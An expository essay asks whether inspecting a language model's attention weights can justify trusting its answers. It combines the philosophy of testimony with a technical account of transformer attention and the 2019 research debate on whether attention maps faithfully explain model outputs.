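# Whether inspecting what a language model attends to can justify trusting its testimony

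## The question and the concepts it uses

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People ask chatbots built on these models about medicines, tax and much else, and must decide whether to believe the answers. One proposal for helping them is to display part of the model's internal working called attention, the numbers that determine how much each word of a text counts while the model processes another word. Two fields study whether seeing those numbers can justify a user in trusting an answer. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, has long studied when a hearer may believe something because someone said it. Interpretability research, a branch of computer science, studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output.

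Suppose a user uploads the manufacturer's leaflet for a medicine to a chatbot and asks for the maximum daily dose. The tablets contain 200 mg each, and one line of the leaflet limits adults to six tablets in 24 hours. The chatbot answers 1,200 mg. The screen also shows the leaflet with a heatmap laid over it, in which the dosage line is brightly coloured and the paragraphs on storage and side effects are almost blank. Does seeing the heatmap make her better justified in believing the answer?

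Some of the heatmap's usefulness does not depend on trusting the chatbot. If the bright patch leads the user to the line about six tablets, and she reads it and multiplies by 200 herself, she believes the answer because she trusts the manufacturer and her own arithmetic. She has used the chatbot as a search tool, which is probably the main benefit in so simple a case. The harder question is whether the heatmap can support the chatbot's statement itself when the user does not or cannot check it, for example because she cannot read the leaflet's language or because the answer combines a dozen passages.

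### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

Testimony is a statement offered to someone as true, which the hearer may believe because the speaker said it. A witness's statement in court counts, and so does a friend's remark that the shop is open. Philosophers disagree about exactly what else counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts C. A. J. Coady's definition, which requires the speaker to have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, with Elizabeth Fricker's much looser one, which restricts neither the subject matter nor the speaker's relation to it. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony is a separate question. For now, it is enough that the user treats the answer as something she has been told.

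Warrant is whatever makes a belief justified. A justified belief can still be false, as when someone relies on a leaflet that contains a misprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treат "warranted" and "justified" as interchangeable, as is common, but record that Tyler Burge separates "entitlement" from "justification". His distinction roughly follows the one between externalist views, on which facts outside a person's awareness can justify her belief, and internalist views, on which the justification must lie within her own perspective. An externalist could hold that users are justified in believing a reliable chatbot even if they never look at a heatmap. The appeal of a heatmap is mostly internalist, because users see it and reason from it.

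Research on chatbots also uses "warrant" in a narrower sense. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) defines epistemic warrant as the scope of support for relying on a particular recommendation, and distinguishes it from correctness, confidence and trust. A recommendation may be unsupported in the user's situation, supported only in some more specific versions of that situation, supported throughout it, or supported beyond it as well. The answer "1,200 mg" might belong in the second category if it held only for adults with healthy kidneys. The paper sorts recommendations into these categories by testing the model's behaviour, whereas the heatmap is a way of looking inside the model.

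A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives examples of the two best-known kinds. Mary believes she sees a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. She now has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her belief false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. He has an undercutting defeater, because the widgets' looking red is now weak evidence that they are red, though he has no evidence that they are another colour. The user with the leaflet would have a rebutting defeater for the chatbot's answer if a pharmacist told her that the limit is 800 mg, and an undercutting one if she learned that her upload had failed and the chatbot never had the leaflet. A defeater can also remove her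 justification without her noticing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a hearer who ought to doubt a speaker, given the evidence she has, loses her justification even if she never feels any doubt.

How much reason does a hearer need before she is justified in believing what she is told? If a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are plainly justified in believing it. If a stranger tells you the same thing, and you have no reason to doubt him and no particular reason to trust him, two families of views differ on whether you are justified in believing him.

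Reductionism holds that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no undefeated defeater for what the speaker says. Anti-reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls non-reductionism, holds that the hearer is justified if she has no undefeated defeater indicating that what the speaker says is false or unlikely to be true. Its defenders call this a presumptive right to believe.

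The reductionist view goes back at least to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume held that people perceive no connection in advance between testimony and fact. They believe witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts, and their trust should vary with that experience. The other view goes back at least to Thomas Reid's *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Reid thought that nature had given people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. He wrote that human judgment about testimony is "by nature inclined to the side of belief" (as printed in *The Philosophy of Reid*), and that it stays there until something on the other side outweighs it.

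The heatmap's role differs between these views. A reductionist user needs a positive reason to believe the answer, and under local reductionism that must be a reason to think this speaker reliable on this occasion. A heatmap drawn for this very answer looks like a promising source of such a reason. An anti-reductionist who extends her presumption to chatbots may already believe the answer. For her, the heatmap is mainly useful because it might reveal a defeater, for example if it highlighted the storage instructions, or settle a doubt she already had.

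### How attention works

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic 2017 model). It then revises these vectors layer by layer. A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer.

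Attention is the step at which information passes between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe the query as a question about what information the current step needs. The keys are what the model compares the query with, and the values carry the content that moves. The vocabulary is metaphorical and the operation is arithmetic:

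Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V are tables that stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The model computes each score by multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results, so the score is high when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns one token's scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The token's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

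Suppose the chatbot is about to produce "1,200" and attends to only three leaflet tokens, "six", "tablets" and "store". Let their scores after the division by √d be 2, 1 and 0, which are invented for this example. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value vector at "six" therefore gets about two thirds of the weight in the output of this attention step.

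Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product score has variance d. With d = 64, as in their model, typical scores would be about 8 in size, positive or negative, and softmax would put almost all the weight on a single token. Its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, would then become extremely small. Dividing by √d, here 8, brings the variance back to 1.

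Because the weights sum to 1, each is a share of the total. A high weight on the dosage line means that its tokens matched the query better than the other tokens did, not necessarily that they matched it well. If the user had uploaded the leaflet for the wrong medicine, the weights would still sum to 1, however poorly the tokens matched the query.

Each such calculation is called an attention head, and a transformer contains many. The basic 2017 model runs eight heads in parallel in every attention step, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own attention weights. Six layers read the source sentence, with one attention step each, and six write the translation, with two each, for a total of 144 heads. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The model adds the output of each attention step and feed-forward network to the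 vector that went in. While writing, the model blocks attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. A chatbot that generates its answer this way can therefore draw on the user's question, the leaflet and the part of the answer it has already written.

To make an attention map, a programmer picks an output, collects the weights that ran from it to each token of the input, and colours each token by its weight. A model with 144 or more heads produces many sets of weights, so the programmer must also decide which head to show or how to average several. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined older models that had a single set of weights for each prediction, which made the map easier to draw. In one of its examples, a model classes a hostile film review as negative and the map highlights the word "waste". A viewer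 naturally concludes that "waste" was largely responsible for the classification.

That reading has been widespread. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that attention might yield more interpretable models, and Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a direct indication of how important its vector is relative to the others. But earlier stages of the model may have mixed information from several words into each vector before attention is computed. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good", though a heatmap would colour only "movie".

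### Faithful and plausible explanations

The viewer of the film review finds the heatmap convincing because "waste" is the word that would have convinced her. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

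Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that forecasts rain and can explain its forecast by citing atmospheric pressure or by saying that the god of thunder is angry. If the forecast did depend on a representation of the god of thunder, the second explanation would be faithful, though implausible, and the designers would badly need to know about it. For users, the danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave her worse off than any other combination of the two properties, because it gives her unwarranted confidence.

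So asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgment out of the evaluation entirely. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. Researchers can test that claim by erasing the words with the highest weights to see whether the output changes, or those with the lowest to see whether it stays the same. This approach assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The assumption looks doubtful for the leaflet, where "six" gives no daily maximum without "in 24 hours", and neither phrase helps if the model missed "adults".

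Strict faithfulness may also be too high a standard. Any explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by model, by task and by type of input, but this has proved hard to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rely on different assumptions and can produce different results across tasks and models.

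### The argument from the attention map

The case for thinking that the heatmap helps the user can now be set out in four steps.

1. The map shows what the assertion was based on.
2. An assertion based on suitable material is more likely to be true.
3. The user can read off the map whether the material was suitable.
4. So a user who inspects the map, and finds that the material was suitable, gains warrant for believing the assertion.

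Step 1 claims that the map is faithful. The argument needs only graded faithfulness, which means that the map must be faithful enough for this model and this kind of question. How natural the map looks to the user is no evidence that it is faithful. The map also can't show what the model learned about the medicine during training, because attention weights cover only the text in front of the model.

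Step 2 is appealing because of an analogy with human informants. A pharmacist who has just looked at the leaflet is a better source than one who answers from a vague memory of it. The step claims only a higher probability of a correct answer, because a model can use the right line and still make a mistake. It might multiply six by 200 and output 1,600, or give the adult limit when the question was about a child.

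Step 3 depends on the user's ability to tell which passages ought to matter. In a short leaflet, she can recognise the dosage line as the right place to look. With a long contract or a set of clinical trials, identifying the right passages may take most of the expertise she would need to answer the question herself. The people who most need the chatbot's help would then be the least able to use the map.

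### Explanation and error signal

Attention can also be used as an error signal, which does not require step 1. An error signal is an internal measurement that correlates with whether an output is true or supported, whether or not it explains the output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary heatmap that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see it do better at their task because they trust the sensible-looking displays and distrust the odd ones. The heatmap is a perfect error signal, but it is worthless as an explanation because it always misstates what the model relied on.

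Probability theory gives the condition an error signal has to meet. Whatever makes the dosage line bright, learning that it is bright raises the probability that the answer is true exactly when bright dosage lines are more common among true answers than among false ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chatbot gets 90% of such questions right and that the line is bright for 95% of its true answers. If the line is also bright for 90% of its false answers, seeing it bright raises the probability of truth from 90% to about 90.5%. If it is bright for only 30% of the false ones, the probability rises to about 96.6%.

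An attention map can also be faithful without helping anyone tell true answers from false ones. If a chatbot always uses the dosage line and makes mistakes only in multiplication, a map of its attention could be entirely faithful and would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The map would be informative to someone who had feared that the chatbot was ignoring the leaflet, but it would give someone who already knew the chatbot's habits no further reason to believe a particular answer.

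The user needs different knowledge in the two cases. With an explanation, she can use her own understanding of leaflets to interpret a single map. She can't interpret an error signal until she knows how often answers that came with it were true in the past. People have long used such signals to judge one another. Hume lists hesitation and its opposite, "too violent asseverations", among the things that make us suspect a witness. A hearer can take a stammer as a warning without any theory of what the witness was relying on, because she has heard many hesitant speakers and has some sense of how often they were wrong. Few people have such experience with attention patterns, so someone has to gather it by running the model on questions with known answers, recording the pattern each time, and counting how often each pattern accompanies a correct answer. The resulting warrant extends only to models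 and kinds of question similar to those tested.

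## Whether a language model's output is testimony

Reductionism and anti-reductionism are theories of testimony, so they apply directly to the chatbot's "1,200 mg" only if that answer is testimony, and on the standard theories it isn't. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this view rests on three assumptions: a testifier must intend to convey something, must be answerable for it as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing that can be trusted. On the usual view, chatbots, unlike people, meet none of these conditions.

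### Intention, trust and assurance

Elizabeth Fricker calls an automatic announcement at a railway station "fake testimony" because it sounds like someone stating when the train leaves, but nobody is stating it. According to Freiman, she also thinks that passengers who learn that a machine makes the announcements keep their basis for believing them. So an output can be worth believing even if it isn't testimony.

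The condition about trust comes from Annette Baier's distinction between trusting and merely relying, under which objects can let us down but only people can betray us. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, contrast a faulty speedometer, which no driver would reproach, with a doctor who deserves blame for missing a common disease. They also revive Bernard Williams's argument that a machine cannot be sincere because it cannot be insincere. A person can believe one thing and say another, but a machine whose output departs from its normal inner state has broken down. Whether current models have belief-like states from which their outputs could depart is partly an empirical question, which researchers study by reading hidden states.

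The assurance view explains why these conditions might matter to a hearer. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells you something gives you a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth, and you may complain to her if it is false. An example adapted from Paul Grice, whose account of meaning Moran discusses, shows the difference. A photograph of a flooded road is evidence of a flood even if the camera went off by accident, whereas a drawing is a reason to believe there was a flood mainly because someone drew it to tell you about it. On the assurance view, a chatbot's answer could at most be evidence of the kind the photograph provides.

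The view has a difficulty with human speakers too. Liars also give assurances, so its defenders must explain why an assurance makes a statement more likely to be true. Álvarez and Espinosa, who are sympathetic to accounts based on trust, think social norms explain the connection, because speakers risk their reputations when they deceive.

### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base an argument on answerability. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as a kind of action.

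1. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs.
2. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly, and only something that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. Outputs that are not testimony give nobody a reason for belief unless a person vouches for them.

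Sparrow and Flenady defend the first premise by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if she could feel remorse. People recognise remorse in one another's faces and bodies, but nobody would know what signs of it to look for in an object such as a filing cabinet. They admit that this defence is controversial, but the overall argument needs only the widely shared conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

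For the second premise they use Brandom's example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't understand that a fire is a reason to get out, and so can't really mean the claim. They add that ChatGPT can output the sentence "red things are coloured", but it can't stop at a red light or take the blame for driving through one. A model that controlled a car could stop at a red light, so the argument has to rest on the model's inability to take blame.

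Step 4 is the weakest. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things, and he allows that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady liken AI outputs to these squawks. They accept that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, though she is responsible for doing so. That makes the outputs evidence, even if they are not assertions. Vouching for a machine also does not always require a complete explanation of how it works. Sparrow and Flenady write that it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed it to be reliable. For the user with the leaflet, such a person's word might serve the purpose that the heatmap was meant to serve.

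Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also conclude that present models do not assert. They require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, and further training for correctness may let it meet that requirement but not the second. They also consider cases in which a model generates assertions on a person's behalf. If a pharmacy put the leaflet chatbot on its website, the pharmacy might count as the speaker, and the user could complain to the pharmacy.

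Other arguments depend more on what models can do. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) claims that models cannot learn causal relations. It infers that they lack a theory of mind (the ability to understand what others think and want) and therefore cannot perform speech acts. Better models could show that the first claim is false, but greater ability would not by itself give people a way to punish a model.

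### Text and the thought behind it

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in the forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that how a reader should take a text depends on the process that produced it. He therefore denies that text "screens off" thought, which would mean that once readers have the text, knowing the thought behind it tells them nothing more. On his view, the process matters even when two people publish identical texts. He argues that model text has no mind behind it, that nobody has staked a reputation on it, and that nobody can be cross-examined about it. Readers also can't trace such text to its origins. If Bob says that Alice cheats and Carol says that she lies, but both are repeating Eve, then anyone judging Alice needs to know that there is only one source.

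The essay mainly objects to people who post model text as though they had written it, and this objection applies less well to a user who privately asks a chatbot a question. She can ask the chatbot which line of the leaflet it used, although its reply is also generated text and may not match how it produced the first answer. The essay's point about screening off bears more directly on heatmaps. The chatbot might get "1,200 mg" from the dosage line or from training text about another brand. The words are the same either way, so a display of the process could in principle add information missing from the answer.

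### AI-testimony, make-believe and modelling

Freiman agrees that chatbots lack intentions and that nobody can hold them responsible, but proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for what they produce. An output counts as AI-testimony if it meets three conditions. First, it states a proposition or allows someone to infer one. Second, an AI generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Third, receiving it feels much like receiving testimony from a person. The second condition excludes a recorded announcement and a phone reading out someone's text message.

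Freiman then defines gaining knowledge by AI-testimony as meeting these three conditions when the proposition is also true. This definition is too weak because it doesn't require reliability. If the leaflet had failed to upload and the chatbot had correctly guessed 1,200 mg, the user would meet every condition but wouldn't know the dose.

A prior question is whether chatbot output means anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, calls this the Problem of Bot Speech. Three common theories of meaning imply that the output is meaningless, even though people often learn things from chatbots. On the first, words refer to things only through the right causal or social connections, which chatbots are said to lack. On the second, meaning depends on a speaker's intention to communicate. On the third, it depends on speakers following conventions, and following a convention requires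 being able to do otherwise.

Mallory's solution is that users engage in make-believe. His main example is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Mallory thinks she was more likely playing along, like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. The text is a prop, like a doll that a child treats as a baby, and it has a meaning within the game that it doesn't literally have. People can use such games to learn about the real world. For example, a pocket calculator produces only marks on a screen, but anyone who treats them as answers can learn a sum.

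This leaves the question of warrant open, as Mallory acknowledges. Someone can play the same game with a Ouija board. A digital assistant is a better source about capital cities because of how it works and what data it uses, so the case for believing it has to rest on those facts. Leighton (2026) similarly argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes over whether models speak treat separate questions about meaning and agency as one.

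Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help much, mainly because defining a category doesn't tell anyone when to believe what falls into it. Bell also objects that Freiman's definition of AI-testimony may exclude interesting cases. Suppose a student generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor realizes that a model wrote it and still learns something about Soviet media, but the essay might not count as AI-testimony because a human selected it.

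Bell proposes to model AIs as human testifiers without claiming that they are testifiers. The method adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. A conclusion about people carries over to AIs if the two share certain observable features, if those features make the conclusion true of people, and if no known difference between people and AIs prevents the features from supporting the same conclusion about AIs. For example, a layperson choosing between two experts should look at their track records, their biases, and whether other experts agree with them. These features matter because they bear on who is likely to be right, and that seems equally true of two chatbots. The experts' intentions make no obvious difference to whether these features matter.

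Bell says that modelling an AI as a person is probably unsuitable where the answer depends on the system's internal make-up, because people and AIs differ most there. One of his examples of a hard question is what a language model must be like inside for its outputs to justify belief. Modelling a chatbot as a human expert can suggest when to defer to it without understanding its reasoning, but it gives little guidance on what a heatmap of its attention adds.

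### Speakers who do not believe what they say

If testimony passes on a speaker's knowledge, then a speaker without beliefs has no knowledge to pass on. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) contains well-known counterexamples to this view. In one, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches her pupils, from good sources, that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils come to know this although she doesn't believe it. In another, a woman always misperceives certain animals and always lies about what she thinks she saw, but her reports are true. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and reports a deer. Lackey concludes that a speaker's testimony depends on the reliability of her statements rather than on her beliefs, though the hearer also needs positive reasons for accepting it.

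These cases give good reason to think that people can learn from a chatbot even if it has no beliefs, but they don't show that it testifies. The teacher lacks only belief, since she intends to inform her pupils and her school can discipline her. One could also reply that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists behind the textbook, who believed what they wrote. The people who wrote a chatbot's training text often believed what they wrote too, but training blends their statements with many others, which makes it much harder to trace what the chatbot says back to them.

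Lackey excludes machines because she holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Her definition counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends to convey some information by it or if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information. Freiman notes that the second condition might seem to admit chatbots.

### Chatbots as instruments

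The main alternative to treating a chatbot's output as testimony is to treat the chatbot as an instrument, like a clock or thermometer. Ernest Sosa holds that a belief taken from an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as having repeatedly seen it give good results or having heard from others that it works. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that such theories concern signs such as a needle on a dial and leave out what a sentence states. Freiman therefore proposed a third category, "technology-based beliefs", and later turned to AI-testimony.

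In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) makes the distinction between testifier and instrument depend on how someone uses the source, rather than on the source itself. A person who accepts an output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while a person who infers something else from the output treats it as an instrument. For the second use, Iizuka requires stability instead of reliability. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is unreliable but stable, so its owner can find the time by subtracting ten minutes. Nobody can learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

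People can treat one another this way. In a famous anecdote, Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares, concluded that the market was about to fall, and sold. This is marginal between people and can be disrespectful, but Iizuka thinks it is common with chatbots. For example, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as *haiboku* (losing) instead of the standard *sokyaku*, and a translator who knew this could correct the word every time. Users can also repeat a prompt with small changes and share what they find, which would be rude or impossible with a human speaker.

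Iizuka also works out what happens when users accept some outputs and ignore others. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted output is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this is about 93%. If *b* is 50%, the user is guessing and the result is *a*. A heatmap would therefore help to the extent that it raised *b*. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, raising *b* from 50% to 70% would increase the figure from 90% to about 95.5%. Iizuka cautions that nobody yet knows how well users filter, or whether chatbots show the signs of error that people have learned to notice in each other.

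A user who checks the heatmap before accepting "1,200 mg" does not fit this classification neatly. She believes exactly what the chatbot output, so she takes the output at face value and regards the chatbot as a testifier. But she also checks the chatbot much as she would check a gauge.

### Familiar ways of judging a source

Classifying the chatbot would matter less if users could judge it as they judge websites and strangers. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), examines five ordinary methods of judging sources and finds problems with all of them.

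Readers trust established authorities, but Magnus argues that a chatbot has a model only of discourse, not of the world the discourse is about. Readers also take an expert style as a sign of expertise, but chatbots produce that style whether or not the content is right. Checking whether a claim is plausible can still expose nonsense, but it is less useful for accepting claims, because a chatbot does not reliably distinguish conjecture from assertion. Readers may also test a source on what they already know, but a chatbot that does well on one topic may fail on the next. In Magnus's trials, ChatGPT gave fairly good answers about an argument known as inductive risk and then got a closely related thesis badly wrong. Finally, readers compare several sources, but asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little.

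Some of this is out of date. The trials used ChatGPT 3.5, mostly in 2023, and Magnus's example of lawyers who cited invented cases involved a chatbot that could not consult a legal database. Many systems can now search for documents and show the user where a claim came from. The denial of authority also seems too strong, since a source with a good enough track record could have some authority whatever its internal model is like. The warning about style is less dated, because style becomes less informative as models become more fluent.

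Magnus is also sceptical of two remedies that developers favour, transparency and reliability figures. Magnus argues that even someone who knew every detail of a chatbot might be unable to predict how often it is right. Reliability figures vary with the topic and the wording of the prompt, and may not carry over to the next version. An attention map shows much less than every detail, so displaying one does not remove the difficulty of predicting how often the chatbot is right.

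### What depends on the classification

If a language model's answer is an instrument reading, checking the mechanism is an ordinary way to justify trusting it. An engineer who doubts a thermometer can examine its sensor, and inspecting an attention heatmap looks similar. But people don't generally need to inspect an instrument to be justified in trusting it. On Sosa's account, a good track record is enough, and most people who read thermometers properly couldn't explain how they work. Inspection also helps only if it reveals something relevant to accuracy, which looking at a thermometer's casing would not.

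If a model's output is testimony, inspecting the model is a stranger request, because hearers do not normally look inside speakers. They ask how the speaker knows, or what others think of her. On the assurance view, inspection may even be irrelevant. As Nickel describes that view, someone who believes a speaker does not treat her claim as evidence to weigh against other evidence. A user who waits for an attention heatmap before believing the chatbot is not taking its word. Reductionists do not have this objection, because they require positive reasons for believing a speaker, and the results of inspection could be one of them.

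The experimental questions about attention are the same whether or not the output counts as testimony. Two such questions are whether the weight on the dosage line reflects what produced "1,200 mg" and whether that line is highlighted more often when the answer is true. Both concern facts about the model. Learning that the upload failed is a reason to doubt the answer in either case, just as learning that a clock has stopped is a reason to doubt the time it shows.

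If the chatbot is an instrument, the user's starting point does change. She needs some basis for thinking it reliable before she believes its answer, because nobody extends the anti-reductionist presumption to an untested gauge. Sosa allows that basis to be someone else's word. If the user relies on, say, a pharmacist who has tested the chatbot on hundreds of leaflets, the question of when to believe testimony arises again, this time about the pharmacist.

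## Whether attention weights explain an output

The argument from the attention map assumes that the map shows what the model based its answer on. In 2019 several groups of researchers tested that assumption on models far smaller than a chatbot. Most of these models read a text and output one prediction, such as the probability that a film review was positive. Whether the findings carry over to today's models is a separate question. The dispute that followed concerned both the data and what an explanation has to do.

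### Two properties of a faithful map

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state, so the hidden state at each word also contains information about other words. Their networks read each text in both directions. A single attention step then took a weighted average of the hidden states, using the attention weights, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained simpler "average" models, in which the vector at each word depended on that word alone. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, recognising from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes, and answering questions about short passages.

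They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also expected the prediction to change if someone changed the weights substantially, since otherwise the old and new weights would explain the prediction equally well.

To check for agreement, they used two other measures of importance. The gradient measure is how fast the prediction changes when the input at a word changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is missing altogether. Each measure ranks the words of a text, and so do the attention weights. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by going through every pair of words:

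τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs the same way.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 for the recurrent model, which means the two agreed on roughly 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the average model, τ was about 0.65, and the two agreed on roughly 82% of pairs. The gap was wider on other tasks, such as telling hockey posts from baseball posts, where τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other in the recurrent model, against about 0.65 in the average model. Leave-one-out scores gave similar results.

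Jain and Wallace concede that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, and that this lowers τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on average those two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. They also concede that attention may give the same few top words as the other measures and differ only further down. That would matter for heatmaps, because viewers notice the top few words. Gradients are not a standard of truth either, so a low τ shows that attention and gradients measure different things, but not which of them is wrong.

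### One review, two heatmaps

Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights, with everything else held fixed, changes its prediction. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention.

They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small margin (0.01 for classification) of the original prediction. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when they fall on entirely different words. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

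The hostile film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste" was one of these texts. The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and τ between the weights and the gradients was 0.29. The search found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and still produced 0.01. Someone who saw only this second heatmap might conclude that "was" determined the prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either to explain the prediction is misleading.

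A little algebra shows how both maps can go with one prediction. Write αₜ for the attention weight at position t, hₜ for the hidden state there, and θ for the numbers that the final layer has learned. Then

θ · (Σ αₜhₜ) = Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ)

On the right-hand side, each position has its own score, θ · hₜ, and attention averages the scores. The final layer then converts this average into a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the score is −4.7 at "waste", −4.5 at "was", and in between at every other word. However the attention is distributed, the average lies between −4.7 and −4.5, and the probability between about 0.009 and 0.011. In an average model, the vector at "was" would reflect only that uninformative word. If the score at "was" were then 0, moving all the attention there would raise the probability to 0.5.

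So "waste" may have been responsible in both cases, because the recurrent network could have carried information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" before attention was applied. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, attribute such mixing to the training task. Training a network only to classify whole texts does not encourage it to keep each hidden state close to its own word. They changed the training to encourage this, for example by also training the network to guess missing words, and concluded that attention can then be a faithful guide to a recurrent model.

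Jain and Wallace found one clear exception to their own results. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. They suspect that a few words in the notes identified diabetes almost unmistakably. A medicine leaflet with a single dosage line may be more like those notes than like a film review, in which displeasure is spread over many sentences.

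### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with altered weights. One of their objections was that a model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, using parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and inserted new weights separately for each text. This showed that the final layer could give nearly the same output with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

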